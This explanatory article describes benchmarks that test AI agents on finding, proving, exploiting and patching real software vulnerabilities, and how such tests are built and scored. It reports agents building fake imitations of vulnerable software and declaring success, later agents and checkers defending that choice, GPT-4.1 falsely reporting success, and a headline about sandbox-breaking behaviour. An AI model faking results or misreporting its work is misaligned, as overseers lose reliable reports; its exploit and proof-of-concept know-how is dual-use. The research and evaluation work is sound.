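# Testing AI Agents on Finding, Proving and Patching Software Vulnerabilities in Real Code

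## What is an AI agent asked to do in these tests?

A software vulnerability is a fault in a program that an attacker could use to do harm, for instance by reading private data or taking control of a machine. According to *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), usually somebody discovers the fault, somebody writes an input that reliably triggers it, and then a developer repairs the code. Researchers now give parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files, read the output and choose the next step.

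The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In a typical task, the agent gets a copy of a real open-source project at a version that contains a known vulnerability. Depending on the benchmark, the agent must find the vulnerability, prove that it exists, turn it into an attack, repair it, or do several of these in a row. The projects are large. The median project in CyberGym-E2E has 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines of code, while the median fix changes seven lines in one file.

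Older tests relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an organiser plants a weakness in a small program and hides a secret string, the flag, behind it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CyberGym* that such idealised settings often miss the complexity of real software, where nobody arranged the code for a solver to get through.

### One invented bug, from discovery to repair

Suppose a small library reads image files. In its file format the first byte gives the length of a comment, and the comment follows. Three functions matter:

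```
read_header(file):
    image.length  = first byte of file        # how long the comment should be
    image.comment = all the remaining bytes   # the comment itself
    return image

copy_comment(image):
    copy = new buffer of image.length bytes
    for i from 0 to image.length - 1:
        copy[i] = image.comment[i]            # no check that byte i exists
    return copy

fuzz_target(file):
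    image = read_header(file)
    copy_comment(image)
```

A well-formed file with the comment "cat" starts with the number 3, the comment's length. If the file starts with 200 but still contains only "cat", the loop copies the three letters and then continues for another 197 bytes, through whatever the program stores next to the comment in memory. C and C++ do not prevent this by themselves. Such faults, called memory-safety vulnerabilities, make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in the Google, Microsoft and Mozilla reports that Wang and colleagues cite. This is partly why so many benchmarks use only C and C++.

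A person or an agent could find the bug by reading the code and noticing that it never checks the length against the comment's actual size. The other common method is fuzzing, which means running a program on a large number of generated inputs to see which ones crash it. A library runs only when another program calls it, so a developer first writes a fuzz target, the small program at the bottom of the listing, which passes each input to the code being tested. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzers to reveal a vulnerability in real projects.

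The file with the false length might not crash anything, though. Reading a few stray bytes often succeeds, and the program carries on with rubbish in its copy. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a set of checks that stop the program and print a report when it misuses memory or does something undefined. AddressSanitizer, which comes with common C and C++ compilers, is a popular one. With it switched on, the bad file produces a crash report, which in simplified form looks like this:

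```
heap-buffer-overflow: READ of size 1
    #0 copy_comment
    #1 fuzz_target
```

The top line gives the kind of error. The crash stack below it lists the functions that were still running when the program stopped, innermost first. `read_header` is not listed because it had already finished.

The four-byte file is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or short program that triggers a vulnerability, usually causing a crash. This one takes a moment to write, but in a real project the input has to pass every earlier check in the program before it reaches the faulty line, so whoever writes it has to understand the whole route from the program's entry point to the fault. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports, according to a survey that Wang and colleagues cite, and much longer when no usable PoC exists.

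Unlike a PoC, an exploit must gain the attacker something, such as the ability to run code or read protected data. If a website used the image library without a sanitizer and showed each visitor the comment from the picture they uploaded, an attacker could upload the four-byte file and get back 197 bytes of the site's own memory, perhaps including a password. That would be an unusually easy exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder goal. It gives the agent an input that already triggers the vulnerability and asks it to run code with privileges the attacker should not have. To do this, the agent typically has to turn a small memory error into the ability to read and write memory at will, and then defeat the defences built into compilers and operating systems.

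The proper fix for the invented bug is one line in `read_header` that rejects any file whose stated length exceeds the number of bytes in the comment. The missing check is the root cause, the fault in the code that makes the crash possible. Someone who goes only by the crash report will look at `copy_comment` instead, and could stop the crash by ending the loop there early. But any other function that relies on the same length, such as one that searches comments for a word, will still read past the end. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real vulnerability in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby programming language. The crash happened in the part of mruby that runs compiled programs, but the root cause was a wrong number in the compiler, which had finished its work earlier and so did not appear on the crash stack.

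### Deciding whether the agent succeeded

In most of these benchmarks, an automatic check called the oracle decides whether an attempt succeeded. The obvious oracle for a PoC is the sanitizer, which either stops the program or does not, but an agent may accidentally trigger a different bug in the same library. CyberGym therefore runs each PoC on the pre-patch version of the project, from just before its maintainers fixed the vulnerability, and on the post-patch version, from just after. The PoC counts only if the sanitizer reports a crash in the pre-patch version and none in the post-patch version.

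Patches need more checking, because a patch can stop a crash without correctly fixing the code. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) checks whether the project still builds, whether the PoC still crashes it, whether the regression tests (the project's existing tests) still pass, and whether the patched code passes the developer's test, which the maintainers added with their own fix. For the image library, regression tests should catch a patch that deletes support for comments. A developer's test might use a file whose comment exactly fills its stated length, to catch a patch that wrongly rejects it. Many benchmarks also keep a reference patch, either the maintainers' own or one curated for the benchmark, as the standard of correct behaviour.

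Some vulnerabilities never cause a crash. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a running example from Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where one user could delete another user's project because the code did not check who was making the request. Sanitizers can't detect this flaw because it involves no memory error. The oracle has to check for the harm directly, in this case by checking whether the project is gone from the database.

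### What the agent has to work with

Each attempt takes place in a container, an isolated package that holds the project and the compilers, libraries and tools it needs, so that anyone can start the task from the same state. The model runs outside the project and works on it through an agent harness, software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and controls when it stops. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the model signals that it is done or the budget runs out. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands all work this way. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) note about their own rankings in *CWE-bench*. Budgets also differ between tests. Shi and colleagues end a standard run after 90 minutes or ten dollars of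 model use, whichever comes first, while the ExploitGym experiments allowed two hours.

The information supplied with the task has a larger effect on what the test measures. For the image library, an agent might get only the code. It might also get a sentence such as "the comment reader does not check the length field", the crash report, or even the maintainers' fix. CyberGym has four levels of supplied information. Its standard level provides the code and a written description of the flaw, so it tests whether an agent can reproduce a flaw that somebody has already found. Only the level without a description tests discovery.

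In CyberGym-E2E's patch-only setting, the agent receives the PoC and crash report and only has to repair the flaw. In its end-to-end setting, the agent must find, prove and repair the flaw itself. CWE-bench has no PoC, and the agent audits the code and then repairs it. The agent gets the code and a description of the system and its threat model (the kinds of attack the system must withstand), but is not told the type of weakness, its location or the number of vulnerable places.

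### Why OSS-Fuzz supplies so many of the tasks

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that has continuously fuzzed open-source projects, with sanitizers switched on, since 2016. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E take their tasks from OSS-Fuzz, which is also the main source for ExploitGym's largest group of tasks, those involving ordinary programs rather than the browser or the operating system's kernel.

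OSS-Fuzz is attractive to benchmark authors because of its records. For every vulnerability, it produces a PoC, reports the problem to the developers and then keeps checking whether the crash still occurs. A benchmark author therefore starts with a reproducible crash and a dated fix, and can use the date to find the code change that fixed the problem. Starting from CVE records, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, is harder. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took this approach, and it cites research in which nearly 40% of disclosures either lacked a working PoC or needed manual repair.

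OSS-Fuzz finds only bugs that a fuzzer and a sanitizer can detect, so the tasks mostly involve memory errors in programs that process files and other structured input. The bugs are also old and public, so a model may have seen the fix in its training data (contamination), or the agent may find it during the test, for instance in the project's version history (leakage). Testing on zero-days, vulnerabilities that the maintainers do not yet know about, would avoid this, but a zero-day has no fix to check an answer against. PatchBench and CWE-bench instead plant vulnerabilities in real projects, so that the answer exists but nobody has published it in that form.

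### Who wants the scores

AI companies use these tests to help judge how dangerous a model could be in an attacker's hands. They usually report the results in a system card, a document about a model's testing and risks that is released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes models that give meaningful help with known attack techniques from models that can run whole cyber operations on their own with novel methods. Anthropic used ExploitGym, among other tests, to judge where the model falls. OpenAI also reported ExploitGym results for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for vetted security professionals, along with a rating under its own risk framework, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Companies also build private tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026,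 Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities the model could rediscover, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Governments and corporate security teams want the same information for their own decisions. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* described a 1 August deadline for US federal agencies to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. A team choosing a repair tool has a narrower concern about whether the patches will hold. Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the PoC but breaks part of the feature is worse than no patch, because people will believe the problem is gone. They add that developers increasingly train models on attempts that passed a benchmark, so wrongly accepted patches would train models to write more of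 them.

Whether a high score is good news depends on the step being tested. A high patching score is encouraging if the oracle is sound, but Wang and colleagues note that a high ExploitGym score means a stronger ability to attack, not a better or safer model overall.

### The main benchmarks

The table gives the number of tasks first reported for each benchmark, but these numbers change between versions. For example, Shen and colleagues worked with 300 SEC-bench tasks, and Anthropic describes ExploitGym as having 869. DARPA, the US defence research agency, instead ran a competition between complete systems, the AI Cyber Challenge. It used 63 handwritten vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java by Shen and colleagues' count.

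| Benchmark | Authors | Year | Tasks | Steps scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 1,507 | PoC, from a written description |
| SEC-bench | Lee and colleagues | 2025 | 200 vulnerabilities | PoC and patch, separately |
| BountyBench | Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | 120, on 40 vulnerabilities | Discovery, exploit and patch, separately |
| ExploitGym | Wang and colleagues | 2026 | 898 | Exploit |
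| CyberGym-E2E | Shi and colleagues | 2026 | 920 | Discovery, PoC and patch in one run; also patch alone |
| PatchBench | Shen and colleagues | 2026 | 213 | Patch |
| Northwestern reliability study | Le and colleagues | 2026 | 112 | Patch |
| CWE-bench | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 2026 | 250 | Discovery and patch in one run, no PoC |

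## How is a past vulnerability turned into a test that can be rerun?

An OSS-Fuzz report supplies a crashing input and the rough date of a fix. To turn this into a test, a benchmark author also needs the exact code from just before and just after the fix, an environment where both versions still compile and, if the test covers patching, working regression tests. CyberGym-E2E gets these through a four-step pipeline, and Shi and colleagues report roughly how many candidates they lost at each step.

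### Finding the fix

For most projects, OSS-Fuzz builds the newest version of the code once a day, reruns the PoC, and marks the vulnerability as fixed if the crash has gone. It does not test every commit (a recorded set of changes to the code), so the fix could be any commit since the previous check. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from ImageMagick, a set of image-processing tools, in which 14 commits touching 83 files lay between the crash report and the check that found the vulnerability fixed. OSS-Fuzz recorded the last of the 14 as the fix, but that commit only updated the project's change log.

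Shi and colleagues use binary search to find the commit that fixed the vulnerability. They take the commits from the day before OSS-Fuzz declared the vulnerability fixed, build the middle one, and run the PoC on it. If the program crashes, the fix came later; otherwise, the fix is that commit or an earlier one. Each build halves the number of remaining candidates, so 14 commits need at most four builds, and 1,000 would need at most ten.

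This search finds the first commit at which the crash stops, which is not always a fix. If somebody changes the fuzz target so that it no longer calls the faulty function, the crash stops even though the fault remains. To measure how often this happens, Mei and colleagues compared their search results with the fixes in a Google database for the 2,219 vulnerabilities that appear in both, and inspected 300 of these by hand. They estimate that 89.4% of their fixes are correct. The rate may be lower for the rest of their collection, because the shared cases are simpler. They have an average of 0.83 dependencies (other software needed to build the project), compared with 4.05 for the whole collection.

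The OSS-Fuzz records contain worse errors. Mei and colleagues counted about 1,500 false entries among 10,440. One entry listed a README edit as the fix for a memory error, which the developers repaired nearly two years later. In more than 300 cases, the newest version of the project still crashed.

CyberGym-E2E partly guards against this by checking the commit message, the short note in which a developer explains a change. Shi and colleagues drop a vulnerability if the message on its fix is uninformative or covers several unrelated issues. This rule would probably exclude a README edit. It removes about half of all candidates and leaves about 1,400.

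Wang and colleagues use nearly the same rule for CyberGym, but GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, also rewrites the message into the description that the agent receives. GPT-4.1 is meant to reject vulnerabilities whose messages are too vague to help the agent, such as "Fix illegal memory access", and keep those with messages like "RawDecoder::decodeUncompressed(): sanitize bpp", which names the function. Two of the researchers checked 300 of its filtering decisions. Of the 150 vulnerabilities it had kept, 6 lacked the information needed to locate the fault, and of the 150 it had rejected, 10 were usable. After this filter and the removal of near-duplicates, CyberGym had 1,368 vulnerabilities from ARVO, and Wang and colleagues added 139 more recent ones.

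In the second step of the CyberGym-E2E pipeline, Shi and colleagues find the last vulnerable commit, which is usually the one immediately before the fix. If it is more than ten commits before the fix, they drop the case, presumably because the two versions would then differ by much more than the fix. They build both versions with the same script and check that the PoC triggers the vulnerability only in the older one. About 15% of the candidates fail at this step, which leaves about 1,200.

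### Getting old code to build again

Containers solve only part of the reproducibility problem. A container starts from an image, a saved copy of all its files, which includes the compiled program and stays the same for years. That is enough for a benchmark that only runs PoCs on saved programs. But a patching benchmark has to recompile the project with the agent's changes, and whoever first makes the image has to compile code that may be eight years old. The build instructions for such code usually download files from the internet. OSS-Fuzz archives the crashing program but not the whole environment used to build it.

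ARVO is the most thorough attempt to deal with this problem, and the main source of CyberGym's tasks. Mei and colleagues tried to rebuild 100 random OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities with both Google's reproduction tool and ARVO. Google's tool rebuilt 37 and ARVO rebuilt 81.

Most of the difference comes from unpinned dependencies, meaning those for which the build instructions name no particular version. Google's tool restores the main project to the old commit but downloads today's version of everything else. ImageMagick alone depends on 15 components whose interfaces change often. ARVO also restores the dependencies to their versions from that time. It intercepts only the download commands and leaves the rest of the build alone, since small changes to an old build tend to break it. Of the 24 sampled vulnerabilities in software with five or more components, ARVO rebuilt 21 and Google's tool rebuilt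 none.

Old builds also fail when files they download are no longer at their original addresses. PCRE, a library for matching text patterns, moved its code from an old server to GitHub, and build scripts that contained the old address stopped working. The ARVO team keeps a list of replacement addresses. Many projects share the same few dependencies, and eight years of OSS-Fuzz history produced only 53 distinct missing resources. The team estimates that maintaining the list takes a few hours a season.

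The build also depends on the compiler and operating system it runs on. Mei and colleagues switched off their three measures one at a time. Of the 81 successes, 54 remained without the repaired downloads, 50 without the old base system, and 46 without the old dependency versions. With all three off, 34 remained.

Problems with build flags, the settings passed to the compiler, are harder to notice. The flags determine which sanitizer the program contains, and different sanitizers detect different bugs. MemorySanitizer reports the use of uninitialised memory, for instance, but AddressSanitizer does not. A program built with the wrong sanitizer may run past the bug without reporting it. Some of the false fixes in ARVO arose this way. The developers had changed the build settings, the crash disappeared, and the search identified that change as the fix. Lee and colleagues cite research in which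 even bugs with detailed instructions failed to reproduce more than half the time unless the compiler flags, library versions and operating system all matched.

Even a perfect rebuild may not crash every time, because some bugs depend on timing. In a race condition, for example, two parts of a program run at once and the fault shows only if one of them gets ahead. Mei and colleagues tried their method on 100 bug reports for the Linux kernel and reproduced 78. Of the rest, 2 failed to build and 20 ran without crashing, mostly because of race conditions.

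One way to filter out unreliable PoCs is to run each one ten times and keep only those that crash every time. A PoC that crashes on 80% of runs has about an 11% chance of passing (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). One that crashes on 99% of runs has about a 90% chance, but keeping it does little harm to the scores. The filter also removes most timing bugs from the benchmark. ARVO has the same limitation from the outset, since it takes only vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz has labelled as crashing on every run. Zhang and colleagues similarly run each of BountyBench's health checks on servers and databases several times, and fix or remove any that give inconsistent results.

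ARVO's check requires a crash before the fix and none after, but it does not require the crash to have the same type or location as the one in the original report. The rebuilt vulnerability might therefore be a different one that the same input triggers.

The latest full rebuild of ARVO took about four weeks on a server with 192 processor cores. It covers 6,138 vulnerabilities in 311 projects, and each vulnerability has one image for the vulnerable version and one for the fixed version. CyberGym's environments took about ten terabytes of disk.

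### Moving the old environment to a newer system

CyberGym-E2E puts the agent in the same environment as the project, so that it can edit, compile and test as an engineer would. The agent harness then has to run there too, and the environment is often too old for it. Current harnesses typically need a version of glibc, the basic C library on which most Linux programs depend, newer than 2.28. Many of the old vulnerabilities come from systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, whose glibc is older than that. CyberGym avoids this problem because its agent works in a separate space and sends each PoC to a server, which runs it on the old program.

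A past vulnerability can be turned into a rerunnable test in two stages. The first reproduces the vulnerability in its original environment to confirm that the PoC and both versions of the code, vulnerable and fixed, are right. The second moves everything to a newer operating system and checks again that the PoC triggers the vulnerability before the fix and not after it.

The second check matters because a different compiler or library can change how a program lays out its memory, and therefore whether a bad read has a noticeable effect. Shi and colleagues do not give a separate figure for tasks lost in the move, but ARVO's results suggest that there were some, since 31 of its 81 successes disappeared when Mei and colleagues stopped matching the base system. The oldest vulnerabilities are probably the most likely to be lost.

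### Finding tests that can catch a bad patch

The steps up to this point could be mostly automated. Regression tests are harder to automate because each project builds and runs them differently, and OSS-Fuzz never needed them. Its build scripts produce fuzz targets with sanitizers, and the tests often need additional software.

In the third step, Shi and colleagues give a coding agent the fixed version of the project in a container and ask it to find, build and run the tests. This cuts the number of candidates from about 1,200 to about 800. Candidates were dropped mostly because the agent could not get the tests to compile, could not find any, or changed the build scripts so heavily that the researchers no longer trusted the result.

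In the fourth step, a human expert reads the test scripts and their logs to check that the tests ran and that the script reports an error when a test fails. Otherwise, a patch that broke the project would pass. The expert also checks that the tests exercise the code around the vulnerability, because a project can have thousands of tests and none that touch the faulty function. If the agent has made a mistake, it gets an explanation and another try. The expert accepted 74%, which gave 615 tasks. Shi and colleagues kept the pipeline running and later reached 920 tasks in 139 projects. They describe the coverage check as the slowest part of the process and hope to replace some of it with tools that measure which lines a test executes.

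### What the filtering selects for

If about 1,400 candidates were half the total, the pipeline started with about 2,800 and turned roughly 22% of them into tasks in the first round. These come from projects whose developers write clear commit messages and fix one thing at a time, whose code still builds, and whose tests cover the vulnerable code, so the tasks are not a random sample. Such projects are probably easier than average to work on, for both people and agents.

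The filters do not seem to have favoured small fixes, though, because fixes for bugs found by fuzzing are short anyway. In ARVO, which has no rule about messages or tests, the median fix adds six lines and removes two, about as few as in CyberGym-E2E.

CyberGym-E2E has a different mix of projects from CyberGym, which needs no regression tests. CyberGym has 34 tasks from nDPI, a tool for identifying network traffic, and 31 from LibreDWG, a library for technical drawings, while CyberGym-E2E has none from either. Wireshark, another network tool, falls from 51 tasks in CyberGym to 17 in CyberGym-E2E, and Ghostscript, which interprets PostScript and PDF documents, rises slightly from 88 to 92. The paper gives no reasons for individual projects, but missing or unusable tests are probably the cause. As a result, the ten largest projects supply half of the tasks in CyberGym-E2E, compared with 38%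 in CyberGym, and a model that is good at Ghostscript's code has a real advantage.

The third step admits a project only if a coding agent managed to build it and run its tests, so a benchmark of how well agents handle projects leaves out the ones they find hardest.

### Starting from published vulnerabilities

CVE records cover many more kinds of software than OSS-Fuzz does, but they often come without a working input. Lee and colleagues used a team of agents to produce the missing inputs for SEC-bench, while Zhang and colleagues produced them by hand for BountyBench. Two newer systems automate more of this work. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-Genie, which rebuilds the vulnerable software and writes both an exploit and a program to check it. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that produces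 complete repair tasks, each with an environment, tests and a reference patch.

| Builder | Candidates tried | Kept | Share kept | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E, first round | about 2,800 | 615 | about 22% | none |
| ARVO | 8,921 | 6,138 | 69% | four weeks on a 192-core server |
| SEC-bench | 898 | 200 | 22% | $0.87 per vulnerability |
| BountyBench | not reported | 40 | not reported | none |
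| CVE-Genie | 841 | 428 | 51% | $2.77 per vulnerability |
| CVE-Factory | 554 | 312 | 56% | 48 minutes per vulnerability |

The shares are not directly comparable because each team filtered its candidates differently before counting. Lee and colleagues began with 38,201 entries from an open database of vulnerabilities. They kept the 4,836 with usable bug reports, then gave the agents only the 898 of those that had a sanitizer report.

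Three agents work in sequence under a fourth that manages them. The builder compiles the project, the exploiter finds or writes a PoC, and the fixer picks the relevant changes from the candidate commits and merges them into one patch. The builder succeeded 81.7% of the time, the exploiter succeeded in 39.4% of the cases where the builder had, and the fixer succeeded in 69.2% of the cases where the exploiter had. Multiplying these rates gives the 22% in the table.

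The exploiter is the bottleneck because it has to create an input that triggers the bug, which OSS-Fuzz already provides for the bugs it finds. The team kept 21 of 34 vulnerabilities in mruby but only 2 of 48 in PHP, whose code base is very large and whose bugs often sit deep in the language interpreter. This benchmark, too, contains only vulnerabilities that the building agents could reproduce.

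Two of the SEC-bench authors then checked every task. They removed patches that developers had posted in the bug reports, since an agent could have copied them. They compared the generated patches with the official ones to catch any that merely deleted the vulnerable code. For 17 tasks the patch did not apply or did not work, so they found a better starting commit. The $0.87 average does not include this labour, and it is unclear how failed attempts were counted. If the average covers all 898 attempts, each usable task cost closer to four dollars, which is still very cheap.

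Reproducing vulnerabilities by hand takes far longer. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which security experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities, or about ten hours each. BountyBench was built by hand from bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The researchers install the software, start its servers and fill its databases with data. They follow the reporter's instructions, which often skip steps, and turn them into a program that carries out the attack automatically. They test the official patch against that attack, or write a patch if none exists. Then they add checks that the software still works, and review each other's code at every stage. This produced only 40 vulnerabilities in 25 systems, but they include flaws that no sanitizer would detect.

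### When the builder fakes the bug

When the real software is hard to install, an agent building the test may write a small imitation with the same bug and report success, a problem that fuzzing records don't have. Ullah and colleagues saw this repeatedly. They also saw agents install the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one, or assume that a server had started without checking. They added a second agent to criticise the first, which fixed small omissions, usually in one round, but an agent that had built an imitation was still using one after five rounds.

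Luo and colleagues' CVE-Factory splits the work among six agents. The agent that builds the environment cannot see the tests or the reference patch, so that it can't tailor the environment to them. Scripts decide whether each stage has succeeded. The security test must fail before the fix and pass after it, and the ordinary tests must pass both times.

Even so, of the 499 vulnerabilities that CVE-Factory reported as reproduced, 187 failed when people checked them. About half of those 187 used an imitation of the vulnerable software, though in 42 cases the real software was unavailable because its code had been deleted or was behind a paywall. Other tasks had tests that searched the source code for a suspicious line instead of running an attack, or left the fix in the environment.

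In the logs, an early agent notes that the program is too complex and decides to imitate it. Later agents follow that decision, and the final checker sometimes defends it. A stricter judge, instructed to ignore such excuses, agreed with the human reviewers on all 500 cases.

The table gives CVE-Factory a success rate of 56%, but the published rate is 66.2% because Luo and colleagues say they excluded cases that were objectively impossible to reproduce. The arithmetic works if they excluded the 42 unobtainable programs and another 41 failures that they attribute to their own test-reading scripts and to outside faults such as network timeouts. Those 41 are failures of the system rather than the vulnerabilities, so 56% seems the fairer figure for estimating how many usable tasks a batch of candidates will yield.

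### C, C++ and programs that parse files

Because the largest benchmarks rely on OSS-Fuzz, they are weighted heavily towards memory errors in C and C++ programs that parse files. Of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, 458 involve reading past the end of a buffer, as in the invented image library, 287 involve memory that the program never initialised, and 163 involve reads from invalid addresses. Together these make up 60% of the benchmark. SEC-bench starts from CVE records but has a similar mix of bugs, because it also needs a sanitizer to confirm each one.

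Every OSS-Fuzz task also involves a bug that a fuzzer has already reached. A single input to an existing fuzz target can trigger the bug, and that input is often short. The median PoC in CyberGym is 259 bytes long. Flaws that need several steps, a logged-in user or a particular order of events are largely absent. An agent's score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a broken permission check in a web application.

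CVE-Factory instead favors software that should be easy to put in a container, and scores this before trying to build a task from a vulnerability. Python and Node.js projects get 20 points and C or C++ projects between 2 and 5, while firmware loses 50. In LiveCVEBench, the set of 190 tasks that Luo and colleagues built with it, 76 tasks involve PHP, many of them flaws in WordPress plugins, and only 25 involve C and 4 C++. About a quarter of the tasks need more than one container, typically for a web application and its database. Researchers who write bugs by hand, or transplant and mutate old ones, can choose the mix of software and bugs, but when they start from public records, the mix depends on what the record keepers tended to record.

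## How is a proof of concept judged?

In CyberGym, the agent submits a single file as its answer. The server runs the pre-patch program on the file and returns the program's output and exit code, a number that shows whether the program ended normally. The agent can change the file and try again, but Wang and colleagues tell it to stop once it causes a crash.

A proof of concept must crash the pre-patch version of the program but not the post-patch version. At the standard level, the agent can test it only on the pre-patch version. If the agent accidentally triggers a different bug, it sees a crash, stops as instructed and fails the task because the proof of concept also crashes the post-patch version.

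### Two runs and four possible outcomes

| Pre-patch version | Post-patch version | Counts? | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | Yes | The file triggers the target vulnerability, or a different bug that the fix also removed |
| Crash | Crash | No | The file triggers a different bug; or the fix is incomplete; or the file triggers the target first and, once that is fixed, gets as far as a second bug |
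| No crash | No crash | No | The file never reaches the faulty code, or reaches it without causing an error that the sanitizer detects |
| No crash | Crash | No | The fix introduced a new bug, or let the program continue to an old one |

In the invented image library, the file that starts with 200 and contains only "cat" crashes the old version, and the repaired `read_header` rejects it, so it counts. A well-formed file crashes neither version, so it doesn't count. An empty file crashes both, because `read_header` tries to read the missing first byte before it reaches the new check. That file doesn't count either, because the bug it triggers is real but isn't the one the task asked for.

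The result in the last row requires a faulty fix. For example, if the new check divided by the stated length, a file with a stated length of zero would crash only the post-patch version. Agents should rarely get this result, since they are looking for a crash in the pre-patch version.

The rule can also accept a wrong answer, because it ignores the kind of error and where it happened. Suppose that files with a false length also crash another function that runs before `copy_comment`. The fix rejects these files at the start, so that crash disappears too, and the PoC counts even though the program never reached the faulty loop. This is probably uncommon, because most fixes are a few lines long and affect little else.

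### Four levels of help

In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran OpenHands with GPT-4.1 at each of CyberGym's four levels of supplied information, with a limit of 100 steps per task.

| Level | What the agent receives | Real situation it imitates | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pre-patch code | Looking for unknown vulnerabilities | 3.5% |
| 1 | The same, plus a written description | Working from a public report that has no PoC | 9.4% |
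| 2 | The same, plus the crash stack from the original PoC | Working from a report that gives the exact location | Higher than level 1 |
| 3 | The same, plus the fix and the post-patch code | Attacking users who have not yet installed a fix | Higher than level 1 |

The level 0 score is not quite a discovery rate, because an agent that finds a different real vulnerability gets no credit. Any test without a named target has to solve this problem. The level 1 description has a median length of only 24 words, yet it makes success almost three times as likely. It usually gives the fault's rough location, type and cause, so finding the right place in the code must be a large part of the work.

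Level 3 imitates what attackers already do. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers study the changed lines to find what was wrong with the old version, which some users are still running. An agent that did well at level 3 could shorten the time users have to update.

GPT-4.1 did not always use the extra information efficiently. It ran an average of 30 commands per task to search or list files at level 1, and 22 with the crash stack. With the fix as well, the average rose to 27, and ten of those commands failed. Wang and colleagues note that agents with more clues about the vulnerability's location often kept repeating simple searches that returned nothing useful.

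### Short inputs and long ones

One of GPT-4.1's successes involved a program that reads MNG, a format for animated images. The description named the faulty function, `ReadMNGImage`, and explained that the bug occurs when one section of the file is shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the code for the function, worked out how the program reads that section, and found a valid MNG file among the project's tests. It installed a tool to view this file byte by byte, made a version with the section cut short, and submitted it. When this caused no crash, the agent added a single zero byte, and AddressSanitizer reported a read past the end of a buffer.

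The difficulty was keeping the rest of the file valid, so that the program would accept it and reach the faulty function. This is harder for formats with more requirements. Wang and colleagues use the length of the original PoC as a rough measure of how complex the input must be. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best when the original PoC was under ten bytes. They succeeded only about 10% of the time when it was over 100 bytes, which is the case for 65.7% of the benchmark's tasks. The type of memory error seems to matter less. Across the ten most common types, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate ranged from 10.6% to 25.0%, and for most types it was close to the model's average of 17.9%.

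More steps would probably not have helped much. Most of Claude Sonnet 4's successes came between steps 20 and 80, while nearly half of all its runs ended between steps 80 and 100 without a working PoC.

Some failures had little to do with understanding the code. GPT-4.1 gave up early or wrongly reported success in about 30% of its runs. In about 20%, it wrote out a very long input character by character, such as a thousand copies of the letter A, instead of generating it with a short command, and often ran over its output limit. OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to ask for confirmation, although no user was there to answer, and solved only 37 of the 1,507 tasks.

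### When the fixed version crashes too

Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 PoCs, in 60 projects, that also crashed the patched version. The rule counts them all as failures, which is presumably right in most cases because the agent had triggered a different bug from the one described.

To find the exceptions, they compared two crash reports for each case, one from the original PoC on the pre-patch version and one from the agent's PoC on the post-patch version. Where the reports looked very similar, a person checked whether both crashes had the same root cause. They found 18 incomplete official fixes in 15 projects. In these cases the agent had done what the task asked. One of the 18 vulnerabilities was still present in the newest version of its project.

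A fix can stop one PoC and miss another. Suppose the maintainers had fixed the image library by rejecting every file with a stated length over 100. The original PoC, which starts with 200, would no longer crash the program, so the fix would appear to work, but a file that starts with 50 and contains only "cat" would still crash it.

One real example is GDAL, a library for converting map and satellite data. GDAL reads JPEG images with a separate library, which needs the calling program to supply error-handling functions. GDAL left some of them out, so a corrupted image could make the program call a function that wasn't there. The maintainers needed three commits to repair this. CyberGym initially used the first commit as its fix, and the agents produced a PoC that still triggered the fault.

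The figure of 18 comes from the abstract and analysis in the version that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its introduction still has 17, and other versions of the paper have different counts. Of the 759 PoCs, 35 also crashed the newest version of the software, and some of these revealed zero-days.

For the 18 tasks, the team replaced the post-patch version with the first version that completely fixed the vulnerability. That later version may also fix other bugs, so a PoC for one of those bugs would now pass. Because this affects only 18 of the 1,507 tasks, it could change a score by at most 1.2 percentage points.

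Comparing crash reports would miss one kind of wrongly rejected PoC. A sanitizer normally stops at the first error, so a file could trigger the target vulnerability in the pre-patch version, then get past the repaired code in the post-patch version and crash on a different bug later in the run. The agent would have reproduced the right vulnerability, but the two crash reports would not match.

### From 17.9% to 97%

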